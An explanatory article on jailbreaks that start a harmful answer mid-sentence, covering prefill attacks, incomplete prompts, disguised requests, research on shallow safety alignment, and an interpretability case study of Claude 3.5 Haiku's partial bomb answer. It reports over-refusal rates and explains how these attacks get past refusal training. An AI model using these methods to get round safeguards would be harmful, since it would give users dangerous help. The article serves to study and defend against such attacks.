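# Jailbreaks that start a harmful answer mid-sentence, and why models finish it

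## How a language model writes an answer and how it learns to refuse

A large language model, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. Developers train these models to decline requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what it was trained to refuse.

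Some jailbreaks work by getting the opening of a harmful answer, such as "Sure, here is", into the transcript. The attacker either writes the opening or gets the model to write it. Because of how language models generate text, a model that would otherwise have declined to write those words will often continue from them. It may refuse at the end of the sentence, or not at all.

### One token after another

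The unit of text is the token, a word or part of one. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard function turns the logits into probabilities, and the software then picks a token, either the likeliest one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. That token joins the end of the sequence and the calculation starts again. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ an answer of $n$ tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product with one factor per token:

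$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the part of the answer that comes before token $t$.

Models learn these probabilities in pretraining, on an enormous body of text, by adjusting their internal numbers (the weights) to make the token that actually came next more probable. A base model is one that has been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions or to refuse. Most human text continues in the way it began. For example, a sentence that opens "The best way to lift a red wine stain is to" nearly always ends with a treatment for wine stains, so the model gives a word like "blot" a high probability. Continuation pressure is this learned tendency to extend text in a way that fits its grammar and content.

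Nothing in the calculation depends on who wrote $y_{<t}$. The model has no separate channel for its own words. It reads them back from the transcript like everything else, and if somebody types ten tokens of the answer by hand, the eleventh comes out of the same computation as if the model had written the first ten. (A model might still learn to react to an opening that looks unlike its own prose, but it would have to pick that up from the text.)

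If someone else writes the first $k$ tokens of an answer, the first $k$ factors drop out of the product. For example, a hypothetical model trained to refuse questions about cleaning might give the first token of a helpful answer a probability of 0.002, and each of the next nineteen tokens 0.9. The whole answer then has a probability of about 0.00027, or one in 3,700. If the first token is supplied, the rest has a probability of $0.9^{19}$, or about one in seven. These numbers are invented, and the effect is this large only because training lowered the probability of the first token alone. Whether this is true of real models is an empirical question.

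The same dependence can also lead a model to refuse. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), a paper on making models safer while they run, includes a baseline that starts each answer with a fixed refusal opening. It uses Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, meaning that anyone can download its weights and run it. The baseline reached 99.0% accuracy on AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, as scored by the paper's judge. But the opening also increased over-refusal, or refusals of harmless requests, from 10.0% to 29.0% on one test set of harmless requests and from 11.0% to 23.7% on another.

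### The chat template and the prefill

A chatbot conversation is processed as one long sequence of text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used library for running open models, describes chat models as "still just language models that continue a sequence of tokens". A chat template turns a list of messages into this sequence, adding control tokens that mark who is speaking and where each message starts or stops. These tokens differ between models. Before the model replies, the software usually adds a marker that opens the assistant turn, the part of the transcript that the model writes. Hugging Face warns that without this marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

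The boundary between user and assistant is a few tokens of text, and the model's behaviour depends on it. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed harmful requests with a short phrase that invites the model to continue. The models typically refused when the phrase was inside the user's turn. When the researchers moved it after the marker that closes the user's turn, both models they tested, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave harmful answers much more often.

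A prefill is text that someone other than the model places at the start of the assistant turn for the model to continue. To create one, the software only has to write the beginning of an assistant message and leave off the marker that would end it. In the library's example, a user asks for an answer in JSON, a structured data format, and the prefill is an opening brace and the first field name, so the model fills in the data without an introduction.

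Developers had good reasons to use prefills. *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a help page from Claude's maker, Anthropic, recommends them for fixing a format, skipping preambles and keeping Claude in character during role-play. In its first example, the user asks for Claude's favourite colour and the prefill stops mid-sentence at "it would be green because", which leaves Claude to supply a reason for a preference it never stated.

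A later guide, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, adds other uses of prefill, including resuming an interrupted answer and avoiding unnecessary refusals. Using prefill to avoid a refusal is the same operation as the attack. The two differ in the request being refused, but prefill works the same way in both cases. The guide also says that, starting with the Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview, a request that ends in a prefilled assistant turn returns an error. Anthropic says newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefill unnecessary. Earlier Claude models still accept prefills, and people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can always prefill its answers because they control the whole token sequence.

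### What refusal training teaches

Refusal training is the fine-tuning, after pretraining, that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, describe the usual recipe as a mixture of two kinds of method. In supervised fine-tuning the model imitates example responses, including refusals of harmful requests. The objective is the same one as in pretraining, now applied to the example response $y$. Training minimises

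$$-\log P(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which is the product from before, in logarithms, with one term for each token of the refusal. The second kind of method works from preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback the model writes its own responses, a second model trained on human judgements scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Direct preference optimisation learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate scoring model.

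The resulting refusals nearly always begin the same way. Qi and colleagues tested two models on the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI test set. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Google's Gemma-7b-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

Part of the explanation is probably that one refusal will do for almost any request, whereas helpful answers about wine stains and tax law share few words. The training examples therefore have the refusal's opening in common. Pretraining also makes a model likely to continue a refusal once it has begun, since text that starts with "I cannot" seldom goes on to grant the request. Making a handful of openings more probable is therefore an easy way to satisfy the training objective, and Qi and colleagues treat it as a shortcut that current models take.

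Refusal words also appear in models that do not write from left to right. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) examines two diffusion language models, which fill in the positions of an answer over a series of steps. In both, "sorry" is first on the list of refusal tokens, which also includes "cannot" and "unable". The list of compliance tokens, which the researchers filtered by hand, starts with "Sure" and "Here".

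During refusal training, a model hardly ever sees a harmful answer that breaks off and turns into a refusal. Qi and colleagues give a reason for each stage of training. People who write training examples find it unnatural to begin a harmful answer and then refuse to continue. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own responses, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it produces harmful openings so rarely that there is almost nothing to penalise.

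Refusal training can also make a model reject harmless questions. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) links this over-refusal to cues in the wording of harmful training requests, and finds that the closer a harmless question is in meaning to such a cue, the more likely the model is to refuse it. The same model can still finish a harmful answer because the answer has already begun.

### Three ways a harmful answer gets started

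To illustrate all three, suppose again that a model has learned to refuse cleaning advice, and that an attacker wants it to write "The best way to lift a red wine stain is to blot it and cover it with salt."

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. For example, if the user's turn asks an ordinary question about wine stains, the attacker writes "The best way to lift a red wine stain is to" in the assistant turn, and the model continues from "to". The attacker needs access to the assistant turn, either through a programming interface that allows prefills or through the model's weights.

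An attacker using an incomplete prompt needs to control only the user's turn. The message breaks off after "is to", so the natural continuation is the advice. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, define the form as a harmful request joined to a phrase that keeps the sentence from ending, with no full stop or question mark after it. In a chat model, a turn marker ordinarily separates the unfinished sentence from the reply, so the model could treat the fragment as something to answer. A base model used without a template has no turns, so an incomplete prompt is the same as a prefill.

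The remaining way is to disguise the request in a form that refusal training did not cover. The model then writes the whole answer itself, beginning "The best way to lift a red wine stain is to". The classic example is a request in Base64, which encodes data as strings of letters and digits. Large models of 2023 could read Base64, although their safety training had probably never included it.

A prefill removes the early factors from the product formula, while an incomplete prompt or a disguise keeps all the factors but changes the prompt $x$ on which they depend. All three lead to the same state, in which a harmful sentence has begun and the model has yet to generate the next token.

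### Competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave the first clear explanation of why that state is awkward for a safety-trained model. Its results are now historical, since the models it tested (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3) are long superseded, but people still use its framework.

They proposed two ways that safety training can fail. The first, mismatched generalisation, explains why disguised requests work. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. The second is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can force a choice between a forbidden answer and one that the first two kinds of training heavily penalise.

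Their main example, prefix injection, closely resembles the prefill. Their attackers could only send messages and could not alter the transcript, so the user asks the model to begin its reply with a particular cheerful opening. By their account, two pressures then act in sequence. First, the model writes the opening because the instruction looks harmless and training has penalised refusals of harmless instructions. Then pretraining favours an answer, because a refusal would be very unlikely to follow such an opening in ordinary text. In a second attack, the user forbids common refusal phrases, which makes the model more likely to start with some other word, after which pretraining again favours an answer.

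The evidence for this was behavioural. When the researchers changed the requested opening to "Hello!", which commits the model to nothing, GPT-4 stopped producing the forbidden content. When they inverted the rules of the second attack, so that the prompt invited apologies, it produced no forbidden answers on any prompt in the dataset. This is decent evidence that the attacks succeed because of the wording of the opening. But the researchers had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, so they could not show that two learned tendencies compete inside the model, and they called their account a hypothesis. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described it as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood.

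Some later versions of the idea also leave out the objective of predicting text. That taxonomy and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) both present the conflict as one between being helpful and being safe. This describes a user who claims to be asking for educational purposes, but it fits a prefill badly, because nobody has to persuade the model to start and the pressure to continue comes largely from text prediction. Deng and colleagues make that objective central again. In their account, next-token training favours a coherent continuation, alignment training favours declining, and the structure of the prompt affects which has more influence.

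### Counting successes

Researchers compare attacks by attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack yields a harmful answer. Kim and colleagues write it as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{Harmful}(Y^{(i)}) > \tau\right]$$

where $\text{Harmful}$ is a score between 0 and 1 for each of $N$ answers, $\tau$ is a threshold, and the bracket counts 1 if the score exceeds it and 0 otherwise. The formula is simple enough, but almost everything depends on how one fills it in. Kim and colleagues set $\tau$ to zero and used another language model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, as the judge, so an answer that finishes one harmful sentence and then refuses can count as a success. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic response to the forbidden request, whether or not its content was accurate. Deng and colleagues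 cut answers off after 32 tokens, too early to catch a refusal that comes later.

Quicker methods have worse problems. Searching answers for stock refusal phrases can miss an unusual or partial refusal. Checking only the first token is quicker still, but "I" is a common first token of refusals. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a jailbreak that led the model to open a numbered answer with the Roman numeral I, which this check would count as a refusal. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *INSEP* that a single harm score counts gibberish and off-topic replies as safe, so a defence that merely breaks the model can look like a success. If one paper reports a rate of 60% and another reports 40%, the difference may come entirely from using different judges.

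### Terms for looking inside a model

Testing the competition directly means studying the model's internal computation, which is called interpretability. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each layer also has many attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A feature is a pattern in the activations that tracks something a person can name, such as the text being in French.

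Ablation means disabling a component, often by setting its activations to zero, and observing what changes. Deng and colleagues use it to classify attention heads. They call a head a safety head if disabling it raises the attack success rate, and a continuation head if disabling it lowers the rate. A gentler intervention multiplies a component's activations by some factor to strengthen or weaken it without removing it.

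A researcher can also steer a model by adding a vector $v$, a list of numbers as long as the activation $h$. While the model runs, $h$ is replaced with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. One way to get such a vector is to average the activations over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. Brugere and colleagues call this difference the refusal direction, and removing it from a model's computations can make the model refuse much less often.

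## Why refusal depends on the first few words of the answer

The caution of the hypothetical model in the previous section depended almost entirely on one token. In June 2024, Qi and colleagues argued that real models come close to this. They call safety alignment shallow when it changes a model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of an answer, just enough to produce a basic refusal. Other researchers had already noticed that fine-tuning affects early tokens most, and some well-known jailbreaks of 2023 exploited the weakness. Qi and colleagues named it, measured it and traced several separate attacks to it.

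### Starting a base model's answer with a refusal

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" reports a prefill attack in reverse, in which base models' answers began with the opening words of a refusal. On the HEx-PHI instructions, the Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time with no prefill. The rate fell to 16.4% after "I cannot", 5.4% after "I cannot fulfill", and 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". With that last opening, the Gemma-7B base model's rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The safety-trained versions, with no prefill, gave harmful answers 0% of the time for Llama and 2.1% for Gemma.

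So pretraining alone teaches a model to finish a refusal, and safety training only has to make it start one. The longer openings mostly worked better, which suggests that the first few tokens of the answer matter, not just the first one. But this experiment only shows that a shortcut exists, and chat models might still have learned something more thorough.

### Measuring the change token by token

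To find out, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models at each position in an answer. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At position $k$ it is

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

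where $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far, and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. It grows as the aligned model favours tokens that the base model makes unlikely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that refuses and one that carries on. At the first token the aligned model refuses with probability 0.98 and the base model with probability 0.10. The divergence is

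$$0.98 \ln \frac{0.98}{0.10} + 0.02 \ln \frac{0.02}{0.90} \approx 2.16 \text{ nats}$$

At the twentieth token of a harmful answer, the aligned model refuses with probability 0.12 and the base model still with 0.10:

$$0.12 \ln \frac{0.12}{0.10} + 0.88 \ln \frac{0.88}{0.90} \approx 0.002 \text{ nats}$$

On this measure, safety training changed the model's prediction of the first token about a thousand times as much as its prediction of the twentieth. If an attacker supplies the first nineteen tokens, the model's next prediction is therefore very close to the base model's.

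However, KL divergence doesn't show whether a change makes the model more or less safe. If training had lowered the probability of refusal at the twentieth token from 0.10 to 0.02, the divergence would be about 0.05 nats, which is larger than in the example, and the model would be less safe. Qi and colleagues also call KL divergence a neutral measure, and they use attacks to check what the divergence means for safety.

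The chat models would mostly have refused the instructions, and measuring divergence along refusals would have shown little about harmful answers. So the researchers had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions, then computed $D_k$ along those answers to compare each of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with its chat version. In both pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

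Qi and colleagues plot this fall as a curve. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report a similar curve for Llama 3.1 8B in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, with a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and about 0.5 at late ones. The divergence falls much less than in the invented example, and more than a quarter of it remains. Some of the remainder probably has nothing to do with safety, because chat training also changes a model's tone and formatting.

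### Does the opening carry the safety?

A difference in probabilities need not matter for behaviour. The better evidence comes from experiments that change the opening and record what follows.

Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the first few tokens of the harmful answers they had collected. Its answers were harmful 42.1% of the time with 5 tokens supplied, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Newer models show the same weakness. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that a 25-token prefill cut refusals on AdvBench from about 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which they describe as deeply aligned, refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill. They counted refusals by looking for stock phrases in the next 50 tokens, so some of the answers not counted as refusals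 may have simply stopped at the end of the sentence.

Fine-tuning gives a different kind of test. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, six updates to the weights raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The predictions for the first few tokens moved the most. The researchers then ran the attack with a training objective that held the first five tokens close to the original model and constrained later tokens only weakly. The rate ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under standard fine-tuning. If refusal had depended on tokens throughout the answer, protecting five of them should not have made so much difference. (It would presumably do little against a prefill, which skips those five tokens.)

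### Why training leaves later tokens alone

The simplest explanation is that ordinary refusal training almost never includes a harmful opening followed by a refusal, as described in the previous section. Qi and colleagues give an extreme case in which training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero, but the model is still certain to complete the answer if that token is supplied. The training examples would not have penalised this behaviour.

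Bach and colleagues think that the problem goes beyond missing examples. They argue that the training signal itself gets weaker with position. During training, each token in an example contributes a gradient, which sets how far and in which direction every weight should move. They define its size at position $t$ as

$$\text{GradMag}(t) = \left\| \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right\|_2$$

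where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and the double bars for the length of the gradient.

They give two reasons why this should shrink as $t$ grows. First, a late token depends on a longer context, so its signal passes back through a longer chain of dependencies and is diluted. Second, an early token is part of the context for every token after it, so the computations at early positions receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes little beyond its own term.

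They add that errors accumulate. Let $\epsilon_i$ be the KL divergence between the aligned and base models at position $i$, and let $\text{Influence}(i \to t)$ measure how strongly the model's activations at position $i$ affect its prediction at position $t$. Then

$$\text{Error}(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \epsilon_i \cdot \text{Influence}(i \to t)$$

On their account, a bad opening pushes later tokens off course, and those later tokens have had too little training to correct it.

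This derivation has serious gaps. The models are transformers, in which attention connects any two positions directly, so the path back from a late token need not be longer. The same weights also process every position. Pretraining adds up the same kind of loss over long texts, and models still learn to predict late tokens. The error formula is also strange, since $\epsilon_i$ measures distance from the base model and would therefore be zero for a model with no safety training.

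Bach and colleagues compare finished models, so their experiments provide only indirect evidence about the signal during training. In one experiment, they count tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. In answers with adversarial openings, they find about 45 such tokens at the first few positions and 35 from position 15 onwards, compared with 30 and 25 for harmless requests. They interpret these tokens as signs of incomplete safety training.

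Whenever the two models' probability distributions differ, some tokens must be more likely under the base model, because both distributions add up to one. The number of these tokens also falls at later positions, whereas incomplete learning should increase. Bach and colleagues attribute the high early counts to "training contention" between the two models. That explanation may be right, but it makes the measure hard to interpret. The most frequent base-favoured tokens are punctuation, formatting and common words. The comparison also pairs the Llama-3.1-8B base model with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from the previous release, so part of the difference may come from the version change.

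In their other, more informative experiment, they lowered the logit of each base-favoured token while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, in proportion to how much the base model preferred it. This cut the success rate of four-token prefill attacks from 47.5% to 0.2%. Eight of the nine reported benchmark scores moved by 1.2 points or less, but the score on ToxiGen, a test involving toxic language, fell by 4.7. The method amplifies the differences between the aligned model and the base model. It would have had nothing to amplify if the two were identical after the opening, so safety training does have some effect on the later tokens, but one too weak to stop most of these answers on its own. Why the effect is weak remains open, because missing examples would produce the same result.

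### Position, or the point of decision?

Two papers from 2026 offer explanations that don't depend on distance from the start of the answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a base model is already good at finishing refusals. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the correct next token's logit is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. A first refusal token with probability 0.02 gets a push of 0.98, while a later one with probability 0.99 gets 0.01, because the model has almost nothing left to learn there.

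To see whether real models behave like this, Lyu and colleagues measured the probability that two Llama base models gave each next token in a refusal and a harmful answer to each of 256 harmful instructions. In both, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions, but it did not reach the values near 1 that their proof assumes. They argue that values around 0.5 are already high for ordinary language and call the result a soft version of the assumption. At 0.5 the training push is still half its maximum, so the gradient has not vanished. Much of that gradient may go into teaching the model one wording of a refusal over another, which would not help it stop a harmful answer.

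Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the harm score. Let $h_t$ stand for the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first $t$ tokens. For training that minimises expected harm, Young proves that the contribution of position $t$ to the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\left[\text{Cov}\left(h_t, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

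Training adjusts a token's probability only to the extent that choosing that token changes how harmful the answer will be. After a firm "I cannot", nearly every continuation is harmless, so the choice of token makes almost no difference and the gradient is about zero. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the position after which nothing changes the outcome. On this view, a shallow model, whose refusal depends on the first few words, is the best solution to the training objective. The objective also averages over text that the model itself writes, which rarely includes a harmful opening.

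Moving the decision to refuse can distinguish these explanations. If the signal fades with distance from the start, the changes should still be concentrated in the first few tokens, but if it follows the decision, the changes should move too. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the conversation before it commits to a decision. The divergence caused by training is spread over the assessment, peaks around the token that states the decision, and fades afterwards. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains a model to reason about safety, reports a divergence on safety data that stays high through the reasoning and the final answer. Both results are evidence against distance as the main cause. In an ordinary chat model, the first few tokens matter because the refusal starts there.

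Young's further claim that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well optimised, looks too strong. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary direct preference optimisation with a version that presents the training material in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe text more at nearly every position. Its average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 9.0 on the paper's measure, compared with 3.3 for the ordinary version. This is probably because preference pairs contain whole harmful answers, so training can act on late tokens that the model would never have reached itself. Qi and colleagues also raised the divergence at later tokens with an ordinary supervised objective, by adding examples that begin harmfully and then refuse. These results support the explanation that training lacks such examples better than the explanation that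 the training signal decays with position.

### Why some answers stop anyway

Skipping the opening of an answer works because alignment is shallow. Training concentrated most of the refusal behavior in the first few tokens, and after them the model behaves much more like the base model. An attacker therefore needs to supply only a few tokens.

The idea that a chat model turns into its base model after the first few words explains failed attacks less well. In the prefill experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat, doubling the prefill from 20 tokens to 40 hardly raised the success rate, and the judge still rated 43% of the answers as not harmful. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same instructions without a harmful opening. If the chat model had simply turned into the base model, we would expect its rate to be at least as high, so some effect of safety training seems to last beyond the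 opening.

Zhang and colleagues found further evidence of this in the models' activations. They interrupted answers partway with the tokens that open an assistant turn, and trained a simple classifier on the activations at those tokens. In validation, the classifier separated harmful from harmless answers with over 99.5% accuracy across several model families. So a model can carry a clear internal signal of harm while its next-word predictions differ little from the base model's. A low divergence at the twentieth token only means that the signal has little effect on the model's prediction of that token.

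The depth of alignment is also not the only thing that matters. Lyu and colleagues found that harmful text inserted after a refusal has begun can make a model return to a harmful answer. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, described deeper alignment as necessary but not sufficient.

The measurements are also of little use for working out when a model stops. Qi and colleagues number tokens from the start of each answer and combine hundreds of answers into one curve. One answer might finish its first sentence at token 14 and another at token 31. If the aligned model became much more likely to refuse after each full stop, these brief increases would fall at different positions, and combining the answers would smooth them into a low curve. To detect them, researchers would have to line the answers up at their full stops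 instead of at their first tokens.

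## One harmful answer followed word by word in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Averages over hundreds of answers hide what happens at any one full stop. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) instead followed a single answer token by token in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They work at Anthropic and studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, so they had the access to a model's internals that Wei and colleagues lacked in 2023. In the case study "Life of a Jailbreak", Haiku starts to explain how to make a bomb, finishes one sentence of the explanation, and then refuses.

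### How an attribution graph works

The study's main tool is the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead a model to one output token. The neurons in a model's multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process the information at each token separately, are hard to interpret because they typically respond to several unrelated things. To draw these graphs, the researchers therefore trained a substitute for the MLP layers, a "cross-layer transcoder", which does approximately the same calculation with 30 million features. Only a small share of the features are active at any time, and many correspond to something a person can name.

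Wherever the substitute's output differs from the real model's, the researchers add the difference back as an "error node", which makes the totals correct but has no interpretation. They don't replace the attention heads. For each prompt, they record how strongly each head reads from each earlier token and hold those numbers fixed, or "frozen". Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe the method in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*.

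With attention frozen, the researchers can split the influence of one feature on another into simple terms. In a later version of the method, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, give a formula for the part that travels through attention. For a feature $s$ at position $p_s$ and a feature $t$ at position $p_t$, it is

$$\sum_{h} a_s a_t \left(v_t^\top O_h V_h v_s\right) \cdot \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

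Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the two features, and $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the vectors that represent them. The matrices $V_h$ and $O_h$ describe what head $h$ does to the information it carries. The last factor is how strongly the head reads from position $p_s$ when the model is working at position $p_t$. The original graphs take that factor as given, so they can show that a head carried information about bombs from one word to another, but not why it read from that word.

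A simple example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct path from Dallas to "Austin". Because the graph describes the substitute model, the researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it on the real one. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, Haiku completed the prompt with "Sacramento".

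Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases in the paper come from that quarter.

### A disguised request and a late refusal

When a user asks directly how to make a bomb, Haiku refuses. The graph for the first token of the refusal, "I", shows that the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. Together with "make", these activate features for making a bomb, which in turn activate features for dangerous requests about weapons and for harmful requests in general. Those features promote "I", which is very often the first word of Claude's refusals.

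The refusal depends on combining a topic and a verb that are each harmless alone. Similarly, Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with either of two household products, but not with both together, which gives off a toxic gas. When the researchers removed the features representing the danger of mixing them, the refusal features weakened and Haiku wrote the advertisement.

Lindsey and colleagues suspect that a model learns about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to general features for harmful requests. These general features are active mainly when a user asks an assistant for something. As evidence, they found very few refusal features in transcoders trained only on pretraining text.

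The jailbreak hides its topic in a phrase whose initials spell "bomb". The user asks Haiku to put the initials together and explain how to make what they spell, and tells it to answer immediately. Haiku writes the decoded word and a full stop. Its next sentence begins "To make a bomb," and lists ingredients without quantities. The sentence after that begins "However, I cannot provide detailed instructions".

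Once Haiku had written "To make a bomb," it was in much the same position as a model whose answer an attacker had started, although Haiku had written those words itself. Lindsey and colleagues also compare the two cases, saying that in both, the model has trouble stopping once it has begun to comply. However, an attacker who uses a prefill can leave the request in plain words, so the features for harmful requests can become active before the answer starts. In Haiku's case, the disguise mostly prevented this.

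### Why Haiku did not refuse at once

In the graph for the first token, features for each word of the phrase combine with features for taking initials, and each combination promotes outputs with a certain letter in a certain place. One favours outputs that start with B, and another favours those with an O inside. These separate influences add up in the logits, and "BOMB" gets the highest total. Haiku never puts the letters together into a word before this point. If it did, it might recognise the request and refuse before writing anything.

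Haiku's mistakes support this account. It almost always gets the first three letters right, but about 10% of the time it writes a misspelling such as "BOMH" or "BOMBO", which would be strange if it had already selected an English word. One group of features for the letter B also did not promote "BOMB" at all. The researchers call this surprising and link it to the errors.

They also looked for signs of harm before the answer began. Features for harmful requests often become active on the line breaks between a user's message and the reply. In the jailbreak, two such features were active on the line breaks and the marker that opens the reply, but at only about 2% of the strength they had on the direct request. A third feature, less specific to refusals, reached 30%. A filter that reads only the request could also have trouble detecting the harm, since the request doesn't contain the word "bomb".

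Claude 3.5 Haiku can represent a word before writing it. In about half of the rhyming poems they studied, the researchers found features for a candidate rhyme word active before the line started. So the model seems to have failed to assemble "bomb" in advance because of this particular prompt, and a prompt that hid the word differently might not have the same effect.

The evidence is partly that something did not happen, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* lists questions about why a model did *not* do something among those that attribution graphs handle badly. It also lists obfuscated language, because the transcoder may have no features for it. The very weak feature activity before the answer is better evidence, because the researchers could compare the same features on two prompts.

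### Why it continued after the decoded word

Haiku had nothing left to decode after the first word of its answer. A full stop followed that word, so Haiku could have started a refusal there. Instead, its next token was "To", with a probability of 87%.

The graph for "To" includes features for explosives and for a request for instructions, but none for making explosives. For the next few words, "make a bomb", the graphs mostly show copying from earlier text and ordinary grammar, with no strong path towards a refusal. Two features that might have led to a refusal were active on the decoded word, but only at about 30% and 10% of their highest levels on the direct request.

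Lindsey and colleagues think Haiku had represented the topic and the request for instructions separately. Attention heads would have had to combine them, and for some reason they did not. The features representing bomb-making became active only when Haiku restated the request in its own words.

The researchers tested this by activating one of the bomb-making features on the decoded word, at ten times the level it later reached by itself. Features for harmful requests also became active, and "I" became the most likely next token, with a probability of 85%. The researchers then tried features for bombs in general, at many strengths. Even the most effective strength raised the probability of a refusal only from almost nothing to 6%.

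Ten times the natural level is a strong intervention. The result shows that such a signal can cause a refusal, but not that the model originally failed to refuse because the signal was absent. The comparison with the general features is more informative, because those features should also have worked if any strong signal about bombs were enough.

The comparison depends on the features being labelled accurately. Researchers label a feature by reading text that activates it, and the choice of text can mislead them. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey describe a feature whose published examples all seemed to be about making bombs. In further tests, it also responded strongly to usernames containing "bomb" and to a bomb emoji. They had labelled it correctly, as a feature for bombs in general, because they had used a more varied internal dataset.

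### From the comma to the end of the sentence

The missing combination had appeared by the comma after "To make a bomb", where both bomb-making features from the direct request were active again at roughly 80% of their earlier strength. Refusing now competed with finishing the explanation. The table gives the probabilities that Lindsey and colleagues report at different points in the answer.

| Point in the answer | Likeliest continuation | Turning to a refusal |
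|---|---|---|
| After the decoded word and its full stop | "To" (87%) | Almost never |
| After "To make a bomb," | The explanation | About 5% |
| One word later | The name of an ingredient (56%) | About 30%, by way of a vague phrase |
| Inside the list of ingredients | More of the list (over 99% at each step) | Under 1% at each step |
| After the full stop that ends the list | "However" (59%) | Most of the time |

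The 5% at the comma is the probability that Haiku writes "I" and goes on to refuse. This probability is very sensitive to wording. When the researchers replaced one word of the phrase with another starting with the same letter, a refusal at this point became highly likely. The disguise therefore only narrowly worked, and the 5% is not a general refusal rate for Haiku.

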